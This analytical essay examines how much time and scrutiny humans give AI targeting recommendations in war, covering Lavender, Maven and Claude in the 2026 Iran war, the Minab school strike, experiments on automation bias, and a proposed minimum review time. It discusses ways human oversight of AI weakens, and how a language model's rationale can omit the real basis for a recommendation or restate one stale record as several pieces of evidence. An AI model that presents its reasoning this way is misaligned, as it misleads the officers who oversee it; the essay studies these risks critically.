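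Elliott and one of his critics disagree about how much review to expect in a large war. The air force said it struck 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that about ten military lawyers were available at any time and doubts they could have examined the targets properly. If they divided the work evenly, each lawyer would have had almost 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but much longer than 20 seconds. These strikes also came before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists, and some of the targets were probably known military sites that officers had vetted before the war.

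A former military lawyer replied beneath the article that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target. He had reviewed thousands and had sometimes prevented attacks that would have killed civilians, but he called legal review a best practice that large-scale combat does not always permit. He also criticised Elliott for relying on anonymous sources. The duty to verify that a person is a militant, however, applies even without a legal review.

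Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, and his co-author Gal Dahan defend the process. According to Elliott, they say that software suggestions then go to a "target room", where lawyers and senior intelligence officers examine them and sometimes send them back. If so, people spent more than 20 seconds reviewing a strike. But the later reviewers could catch a mistaken identity only if they rechecked the intelligence behind it. A lawyer may correctly conclude that a Hamas fighter is a lawful target without noticing that his phone now belongs to his brother.

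The IDF has not argued that checking a person's sex would be enough. Its directives require an independent examination by an analyst, and a 20-second check of a voice would not satisfy them even if the law required less. The dispute is therefore mainly about what officers did in the autumn of 2023. If the software logged when an analyst opened each name, which sources the analyst consulted and when approval followed, the logs could show how common such short reviews were.

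## 2025 and 2026: tests with soldiers and cadets

Researchers without access to such logs have studied simulated decisions instead. In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky found that Israeli military personnel trusted targeting software less than they trusted human analysts. In other experiments, American cadets and Australian trainee officers also did not defer to machines wholesale. The three studies differ in how much time they gave participants and in whether they checked that participants' decisions were right.

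### Two experiments with Israeli personnel

The Israeli researchers built a replica of a real targeting system's interface and functions and tested it on 2,015 people in two experiments, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced (*AI for Military Support*, 2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey. Participants assessed intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a simulated target. A reader's summary beneath Schneier's post says the second experiment also showed three items of source data for each strike.

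Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Neither Shereshevsky's account nor the abstract gives the size of the gap or mentions a time limit, so these results can't show what the same people would do with twenty seconds per target.

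One of Schneier's readers, who had worked with analysts, pointed out that an analyst who is shown source data can examine the inputs on the screen but can't tell whether the software has left others out.

### Whether less aversion is an improvement

A gap between two approval rates can close because the lower rate rises or because the higher one falls. Suppose officers approve 60 of 100 strikes recommended by human analysts and 50 of 100 recommended by software. Extra detail could raise the software figure to 60 or lower the analyst figure to 50. Either change would close the gap, but only the rise in the software figure would mean more strikes.

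Even if approvals of the software's recommendations rise, the result may be better or worse. Suppose that 80 of its 100 recommendations are right, and that officers who see no explanation approve 50 of them without telling good from bad. An explanation then leads them to approve ten more:

| The ten added approvals | Right strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, so none added | 40 | 10 |
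| All ten are right | 50 | 10 |
| Same mix as before | 48 | 12 |
| All ten are wrong | 40 | 20 |

The last three rows all show 60 approvals, so counting only approvals would show the same drop in aversion in each. According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which would fit the second row best. But the reported findings concern willingness to approve strikes, not whether the approved strikes were right.

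Caution about software can also be reasonable when many civilians are at risk. As a simplification, an officer should approve a strike only if

p × V > H

where p is the chance that the target is genuine, V is the military value of hitting a genuine target, and H is the expected harm to civilians, measured in the same units. The officer therefore needs p to be greater than H / V. Suppose that she trusts human analysts to be right 90 percent of the time and the software 80 percent. If H / V is 0.5, she approves both recommendations. If it is 0.85, she approves only the analysts'.

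Her opinion of the software is the same in both cases, but a survey would show a gap only where collateral damage was high. The Israeli researchers found a similar pattern. The gap is algorithm aversion, in the sense of a mistake, only if the software is at least as reliable as the analysts. An officer who knows nothing about a new system's record has some reason to assume it is less reliable.

### Cadets and aircraft silhouettes

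At West Point, Kahn and colleagues recorded whether people followed good or bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each identification.

In eight of the nine experimental conditions, the cadets then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. A note said either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that both were still going on, but it gave no reasons for the recommendation. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

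| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| ... when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| ... when testing was still going on | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |

Kahn and colleagues' descriptive statistics give higher switching rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, and the paper doesn't explain why the two sets of figures differ. In both sets, cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as the public did. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group.

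The percentages in the last row are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and experience of AI.

Part of the difference may still come from skill. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to keep a first answer. The adjustment should account for some of this, but five practice rounds measure ability only crudely.

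The experiment compared cadets with other young people, not trained cadets with untrained ones, so it did not test whether training makes cadets more appropriately sceptical of AI. Defense One (2026) nevertheless reported the result as reassuring news that such training works. West Point may attract or select people who are more confident in their own judgment. The cadets also took part three years later than the other group, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

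### What counts as rejecting advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds, and members of the public did so in 45.1 percent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures probably include many people who agreed with the AI.

The paper counts advice as followed only if the person switched to it. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, and then received the same answer from the AI, had nothing to switch. The analysis was supposed to cover advice that contradicted the first answer, but its total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice:

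236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524

By design, the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, or about 258. Cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these and switched in about 29. If their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 229. They would then have rejected correct advice in only about 30 rounds, or 6 percent of all rounds instead of 44 percent.

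Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 20 times, so by this estimate the advice corrected about 29 answers and made 20 wrong. The small benefit isn't surprising, since the AI was right only half the time. Ignoring it was sensible whenever a cadet could see the aircraft's features. The low switching rate is evidence that cadets can resist an unreliable AI, but it is weak evidence about whether they would make good use of a reliable one.

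The note about testing was equally uninformative, because advice from an "extensively tested" source was wrong as often as any other. Cadets therefore gained nothing by following it nearly twice as often. Kahn and colleagues see this preference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It might be in service, where a system that has passed long trials usually is more accurate, but a claim of testing, like a confidence score, still gives a person nothing to check.

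The time limit applied to the cadets' first identification. Kahn and colleagues don't say whether it also applied when cadets decided what to do with the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would scrutinise a recommendation in seven or twenty seconds. Asking cadets for an answer before giving them the advice may also have led them to keep their own answers, as it did with participants in some of the civilian experiments.

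### Trainee gunners in Australia

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which 81 Australian trainee officers had to decide whether to shoot. Each watched 12 video clips through the sight of a simulated remote-controlled gun, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared and eventually produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainees' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

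Some clips carried text labels like those that object-recognition software displays. Equal numbers of clips had correct and incorrect labels, and others had none. The first 54 trainees saw clear clips. The labels made no difference, so the researchers blurred and darkened the clips for another 27 trainees, expecting them to need the labels more.

| Share of decisions that were right | Correct labels | No labels | Incorrect labels |
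|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred picture | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. But the clear round had about 216 decisions for each type of label, so the margin of error on a difference between two of these percentages is roughly 8 points. In the smaller blurred round, it is about 12. Incorrect labels could have caused one extra mistake in every ten decisions without producing a statistically significant result.

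In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss why the trainees may have given the labels so little weight. The briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, which would have happened early because half the labels were wrong.

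Unlike the cadets, the trainees might have done better by paying more attention to correct labels. In one series of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. Using a model, the researchers estimate that trainees made the right decision 94 percent of the time with the rifle and 32 percent with the camera when the picture was clear, the stranger wore military clothing and the labels were incorrect. Both estimates were the same with correct labels, although those labels would have identified the camera for any trainee who mistook it for a weapon.

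Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that, with a clear picture, trainees decided correctly 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent of the time when they should have shot. This conflicts with the paper's own estimates for the rifle and the camera. The figures make sense if 96.1 percent of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9 percent of decisions to shoot were right. Almost a third of the shots would then have been at someone holding a camera or a phone, and the trainees' main fault would have been firing too readily. They usually remained confident even when they were wrong.

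Each clip lasted about 20 seconds, as long as operators reportedly spent reviewing each name from Lavender. Several trainees found this too slow and felt no urgency. The researchers suspect that the trainees relied less on the labels because they had ample time. Like the civilian puzzles, the clips put most of the evidence on the screen, so the experiment can't show what happens when 20 seconds is too short for the necessary checks.

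### Distrust and rubber-stamping

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have repeatedly claimed that people will rubber-stamp AI targets, and that this repetition risks turning the claim into conventional wisdom without evidence. People are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, and the stakes of a strike are among the highest. Shereshevsky also warns that the Israeli study is only one study, with clear limitations, and calls for research on the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

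The opposing side emphasises those conditions. ARI argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic operational conditions, because machines work faster than people can think and leave them too little time to decide. RUSI says the hurried reviews reported from Gaza probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither could show how people judge recommendations at the end of a long shift. Participants also had no quota and no commander demanding more targets.

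A quota can produce rubber-stamping even among people who distrust the software. An officer who must supply 50 targets from a list of 55 can reject at most five, whatever she thinks of the rest. A survey showing that she is averse to algorithms and a news report that she approves almost everything could therefore both be correct. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that if procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are caused by a decision by senior officers, not by the operator's bias.

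When software generates the list of targets, the list itself may also limit what a reviewer can decide. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the reviewer may never see other targets or the option of not striking at all. An experiment in which people approve or reject one recommendation at a time has this limit built in.

These objections show why the surveys aren't conclusive evidence of what happens in war, but they don't show how common rubber-stamping is. RUSI's explanation rests on disputed press reports and doesn't separate the effect of fatigue from the effects of quotas and automation bias. These causes need different remedies, since shorter shifts would help tired analysts but wouldn't change a commander's demand for 50 targets a day.

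Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a greater danger than deference. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often refrained because they couldn't find or strike every one. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. If officers approved 90 percent of the analysts' targets but only 45 percent of the software's, they would still approve about 8,200 strikes instead of 90. Shereshevsky describes this argument as theoretical, and it is uncertain whether an army without such software would attack much less. But if the software did raise the number of targets this much, even strong algorithm aversion would do little to limit strikes.

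### Testing people with a system that is usually right

The cadets and the trainee gunners both worked with an adviser that was wrong half the time, even more often than in most of the civilian experiments. A fielded system might be wrong once in 100 cases. If the 236 cadets had used such a system for ten rounds each, they would have seen only about 24 wrong recommendations in total, too few for a precise estimate of how often people catch such errors.

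Longer sessions would solve this problem and also test fatigue. An operator who reviews one recommendation every 20 seconds for eight hours sees 1,440, of which about 14 would be wrong. Twenty operators would encounter about 288 errors in one shift. Researchers could give explanations to half of the operators and compare how many errors each group caught in the first and last hours, and how many correct recommendations each group rejected.

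## 2024 to 2026: Maven, the Iran war and written rationales from language models

In 2024 the journalist Katrina Manson reported that one US targeting officer could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target fell from 120 seconds to 45.

Some of the lost 75 seconds may have been spent on chores that Maven now does, such as finding images or copying coordinates between programs. Assuming the officer now spends all 45 seconds on judgment, the time for judgment has risen from 30 seconds if those chores took 90 seconds of the original two minutes, but has halved from 90 seconds if they took only 30. Both cases are consistent with the two hourly rates.

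### From sensor data to an approved target

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the project's best-known product, a platform from the data company Palantir that puts intelligence from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The two accounts give roughly these steps:

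| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in images and video with a yellow box | Analysts confirm or correct the label |
| Select | Shows other intelligence about the same place | Staff remove unlawful targets and rank the rest |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | Commanders approve or dismiss the target |
| Match | Ranks aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | An operator picks one and orders the strike |
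| Assess | Displays images of the result | Analysts judge the damage |

Operators click to approve or disapprove targets in Target Workbench, a part of Maven, and can send orders from there directly to weapons systems, according to the news site Hvylya. A former official told the Washington Post that, for US targets in general, legal advisers review each nomination and a three-star commander usually approves it. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the Post's article, under the title *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

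The 45 seconds are therefore the time one person spends at one step, and other people may review the same target before or after. If three reviewers each catch half of all errors independently, one error in eight gets through (0.5³ = 0.125). But if all three rely on the same wrong database entry, they will all miss the errors it causes.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Probasco reports that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets for the US in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard the larger cell as the most efficient targeting cell in US military history. The comparison somewhat overstates the smaller cell's performance, because it was working in an exercise and the larger one in a war.

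Army leaders hope to go much further, to 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each of which selects or dismisses a target. If 20 people split these equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. C4ISRNET, a trade publication, quotes a version of the goal in which the system and its soldiers help "a commander" get through all 1,000. That would leave the commander 3.6 seconds per decision, enough to read about 14 words. In practice, a commander would have to delegate most of the decisions or approve targets in batches.

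CSIS cites a larger claim from Manson's book *Project Maven*. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Together these would make it 50 times faster, matching the rise from 100 to 5,000 targets a day that Hvylya reports. With the same number of reviewers, 50 times as many targets would cut a half-hour review to 36 seconds.

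### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could before Maven existed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed the declaration's authenticity. By 11 March, Centcom had hit 5,500 targets.

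These numbers do not show that reviews were short. Strikes averaged about 42 an hour on the first day and about 19 an hour over the first 12 days. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, which 14 people working at any one time, in shifts, could finish in a day. Much of the work could also have been done earlier. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, and a former US official said the Pentagon had been developing targets in Iran for decades. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, so the tenfold increase cannot be attributed to Maven alone.

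Accounts of Maven's role in choosing targets rely mostly on anonymous sources. They told the Post that during the planning Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The US version ran partly on Anthropic's model Claude, and two people familiar with its use said the combination had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. A New York Times article, republished as Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), describes a smaller role for Claude. It reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude sorted the material and officers or other parts of Maven turned it into targets, but that is an inference. Neither article reports what Claude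 wrote about any particular target or how many suggestions people rejected.

Officials have been clearer about who makes targeting decisions than about how they make them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and also that AI could turn work that had taken hours or days into seconds. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that appropriate human judgment is what matters, the standard that Directive 3000.09 already sets. Cooper's statement could be true even of very brief reviews, because an officer who approves a target after 45 seconds has still made the final decision.

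The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon left open how long a person should spend reviewing a strike before approving it. CSIS reports that Anthropic refused a contract that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude and removed the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic's restriction on weapons concerned machines that act without a person, so it would not have set a minimum review time for strikes that a person approves.

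### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more.

By March, a preliminary US military inquiry had traced the strike to outdated data. The New York Times reported that Centcom officers created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) information that still labelled the building a military target. Two sources briefed on the findings told Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore of CNN the same. The school had once been part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a fence was built between them between 2013 and 2016. Later satellite images showed three public entrances,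 a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

Intelligence officers are supposed to compare older DIA records with newer imagery. In March, investigators could not yet explain why no one had checked the data. They had looked into whether AI models or other software were to blame. Officials tentatively thought this unlikely and suspected ordinary human error. In July the results were still unpublished, and CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

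The UN mission concluded in September that the missile was aimed at the school. That finding is compatible with a labelling error, since officers may have meant to hit the building while believing it was part of the base. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* describes the mission's findings more cautiously than YAC News does. AI's role in the strike remains unsettled, and none of these accounts gives the time anyone spent reviewing the target.

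Tempo may have contributed even if AI did not. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets might not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale. Another said that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Centcom. These are informed guesses about the process, not findings about the school. The Post's sources also disagreed about what the US had thought the building was, with one saying that officials had identified it as a factory.

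Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, raises the possibility that Maven or a similar tool passed on the old label without checking it, "with a false aura of analytical confidence". The software would then have made people less likely to look for an error it had not caused. People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA gave the military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. Planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the military bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

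Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, who works with AI, gives a different account in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He writes that people did validate the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. He cites no evidence, and his account is hard to reconcile with the investigators' question about why nobody had double-checked the data. But if he is right, the reviewers had the imagery and still missed the school, so more time alone might not have saved it.

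A building doesn't move, so officers could have checked it long before the war. If comparing a record with a recent image took five minutes, checking all 5,500 targets hit by 11 March would have taken 458 hours, or about three eight-hour shifts for twenty analysts. Some images would have needed a longer look, and analysts might have missed a school without a playground. But the features in Minab were visible in commercial satellite images. Just Security argues that the legal duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target requires at least reasonably current data.

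Operators may have had a second chance to review the strike after the first missile hit. Just Security reports that the principal then moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, which implies that minutes passed before the next impact, but a father who was at the school told the Post that he heard two more blasts five or ten seconds after the first. Ten seconds would have been too short for anyone to examine an image of the damage and reconsider. Several minutes might have been enough if the remaining missiles had not yet been launched or could still be redirected.

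### Whether the saved time goes to scrutiny

The military's best argument for Maven is that faster preparation leaves people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Stanley said staff had moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Joseph Votel, who led Centcom from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his command often had too few analysts to use all its information. Some of the unused information could have shown that a target was civilian.

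The argument is especially strong for targets that move. Fecteau points out that in 1991 Iraqi crews could fire a Scud missile and drive away before US forces struck them. Suppose a launcher stays in place for ten minutes and preparing the target takes nine, which leaves a commander one minute to decide. Software that cuts preparation to one minute gives the commander nine. But if the software finds ten launchers in the same ten minutes and one commander has to decide on all of them, each gets 54 seconds, slightly less than the minute available without the software. Taking on all ten may still be the right choice, since the other nine could fire on a city, but the commander then uses the saved time for more strikes rather than more thought about each one.

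Cukor's percentages allow a rough test of which has happened. If 2,000 people spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, they did as much analysis as 60 people doing it full time. The cell of 20 could do at most a third as much for the same output, even if Maven had taken over all the gathering. The same percentages give the opposite result for the targeting officer's two minutes, which would include 3.6 seconds of analysis before Maven and up to 45 seconds afterwards. Neither result is a measurement, because Cukor was speaking loosely about intelligence work in general and many of the 2,000 people probably had other duties. The results differ because the first comparison includes a cut in staff. Commanders can turn the saved time into scrutiny if they keep their analysts when the software arrives, but may not be able to if they use it to shrink the team.

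So far, the military has mostly rewarded speed. Probasco writes that General Erik Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and later at Centcom, judged the project by the efficiency of targeting. Brigadier General John Cogbill, Centcom's deputy director of operations, told an interviewer that "Shortening kill chains is universally good." A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and human review is one of those steps. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that speed will keep winning out over deliberation as long as every metric rewards only momentum.

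There are also signs of scrutiny. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. During the Iran war, the US brought in extra analysts to vet targets as conditions on the ground changed. This shows that commanders can make more time for review by adding staff when they want to, though it also suggests that there were too few analysts already in place. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its productivity figures cover targets, staff and speed, not how many wrong targets reviewers caught.

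At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is directly relevant to Cooper's assurance, but it doesn't show how often people approve strikes without time to check them.

### What the Somalia figures can show

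If Maven gave people more time to judge, civilian harm might be expected to fall, other things being equal. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tested this for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. According to Manson's book, the US introduced Maven's computer vision at an air base in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars had records of alleged US strikes there from before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the table adds the number of deaths per strike:

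| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

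The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, by about 6 percentage points, but this could be due to chance because the margin of error on a difference between samples of this size is about 11 points. Neither increase shows that Maven was responsible. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty before a strike. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

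Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), in the version published by The Intercept, therefore claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they don't rule out a benefit, because looser rules could have hidden one. They cover an early detection program in a small campaign, without the language models that Maven used in 2026, and they don't include review times. They still weaken any argument that treats greater accuracy as an established result of faster targeting.

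Shabibi also describes a case in which AI gave people an additional decision to make. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the yellow box it drew did not show who was inside.

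### A page written in seconds

Language models can add a written argument to a detection. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. A demonstration that Palantir published in March 2026 showed Maven passing detections from drone sensors to an AI agent, which produced insights and recommended next steps. The public descriptions don't establish that officers in the Iran war received a written argument for each target, so the example that follows is hypothetical.

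Suppose that a model writes a 300-word rationale for every target and that an officer has 45 seconds for each. An average reader needs about 76 seconds for 300 words. If the officer also needs 5 seconds to decide and 20 to check one fact against another source, the options are:

| What the officer does | Reading | Checking | Words read | Targets per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads until it is time to decide | 40 seconds | None | 159 | 80 |
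| Reads the beginning and checks one fact | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 79 | 80 |
| Reads everything and checks one fact | 76 seconds | 20 seconds | 300 | 36 |

To read the whole rationale and check one fact, the officer would have to slow to almost the old pace of 30 targets an hour. At 80 targets an hour, the model would produce 24,000 words an hour, but the officer could read at most 14,280. Hiring a second officer would provide enough reading time, but the unit could generate still more text at almost no cost, so the shortage could soon return.

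The order of the text matters a great deal at this speed. An officer who stops after 159 words will miss a note near the end that the newest image is four years old. A 60-word summary would take 15 seconds to read, but the model would have to choose what to leave out, and the officer could not tell from the summary whether it had dropped the important doubt.

An officer who reads every word of a rationale may still not learn why the system chose the target. A vision program might detect a building, a ranking program might move it up the target list, and a language model might then write the explanation. If the language model receives only the label, score and location, its explanation can't identify which features of the image led to the detection. It can only give reasons that would fit. When one model both recommends the target and explains the choice, the explanation is still generated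 text, and nothing guarantees that it mentions everything that influenced the recommendation. For example, a passage about a building's military history could be entirely true even though the system ranked the building highly because it stood next to a base.

Old data creates a further problem, because a model can repeat one record in several ways. Suppose that a database entry from 2012 lists a building as naval storage. The rationale might state that the building belongs to a naval compound, that it supports naval logistics, and that it is consistent with known military use of the site. An officer might take these for three pieces of evidence. If the odds that the building is military start at 9 to 1, and each independent piece of evidence makes that three times as likely, the odds become

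9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1

or a probability of more than 99 percent. But all three sentences come from the entry that produced the original odds, so these should stay at 9 to 1, or 90 percent. For 1,000 such buildings, the officer would expect about 4 mistakes when the true number was about 100. Fecteau, who defends the military's use of AI, warns of a similar effect, in which people validate a model's logic instead of challenging it. Members of the public who read GPT-4o's explanations in an earlier experiment likewise followed its predictions more often without becoming more accurate.

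A language model might be more useful for finding contradictions than for writing arguments. It could compare the date of each database record with the date of the newest image and search public sources for signs of a school. The school in Minab had had an online presence for years, according to Just Security. If the model flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, analysts could spend 20 minutes on each flagged target. That would take about 17 hours of work, which four people could finish in half a day. They would also have to spot-check the other 950, because the model would miss some errors. Talbert, who has worked with military AI, considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

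## 2026: proposals to guarantee review time or move the judgment

US policy sets no minimum time for examining a machine's recommendation before a strike. In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between the machine's recommendation and the engagement.

The rule would cover lethal attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exempt systems that destroy munitions already in flight, including Trophy, Iron Fist and the guns that intercept rockets and mortar shells. Commanders could waive it for a mission if they notified Congress, similar to the notice the government already gives for some cyber and covert operations. They could also require longer reviews, for instance where many civilians live nearby.

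An average reader reads about 20 words in five seconds. If deciding and pressing a key takes two of those seconds, the officer can read only about 12 words and has no time to consult a second source. ARI calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition" and also wants training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect their staff to question it. The best argument for the floor is that none of these measures can help an operator who has no time.

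### Where the five seconds come from

The lower limit of five seconds comes from studies of drivers retaking control of automated cars, who took about three to seven seconds to become aware of the traffic. But an officer with the same awareness of a situation would only be ready to start questioning a machine's label. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, people judging students' records caught more of the AI's false predictions with 25 seconds than with 10, so their checking was still improving well past seven seconds.

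The upper limit on review time comes from research on combat identification. In her article for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Viteznik writes that soldiers identified others less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late, and she treats this as the point where waiting becomes harmful. But the soldiers were working from late data, which is different from taking longer to decide. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres in ten seconds, so a late update shows it in the wrong place. An officer who spends ten seconds on a display that keeps updating doesn't have this problem. The finding is a good reason to buy faster data links, but it doesn't show how long a review should last.

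ARI also argues that operators with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, which would also apply to operators with five. The paper addresses this by describing five seconds as the minimum time in which judgment is possible, not the ideal. The figure is therefore a compromise between human limits and the military disadvantages of a longer delay, and the research does not point to five seconds specifically.

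### What the floor would have changed

Most reported review times were already longer than five seconds, so a five-second minimum would not have extended them. Captain Rogers had nearly four minutes, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, the targeting officer using Maven had 45 seconds, and the Israeli officer B. had 20 seconds.

By contrast, a five-second pause might have let the tactical director notice the mistake in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, when the Patriot launched as soon as the director brought the launchers to ready. But the proposal exempts time-critical defences against missiles, and the computer had labelled the track a ballistic missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also saw a missile on their screen. If the exemption depends on the machine's own label, it removes the pause when a wrong label is most dangerous. Congress could avoid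 this by exempting only weapons such as Trophy, which cannot hit an aircraft miles away.

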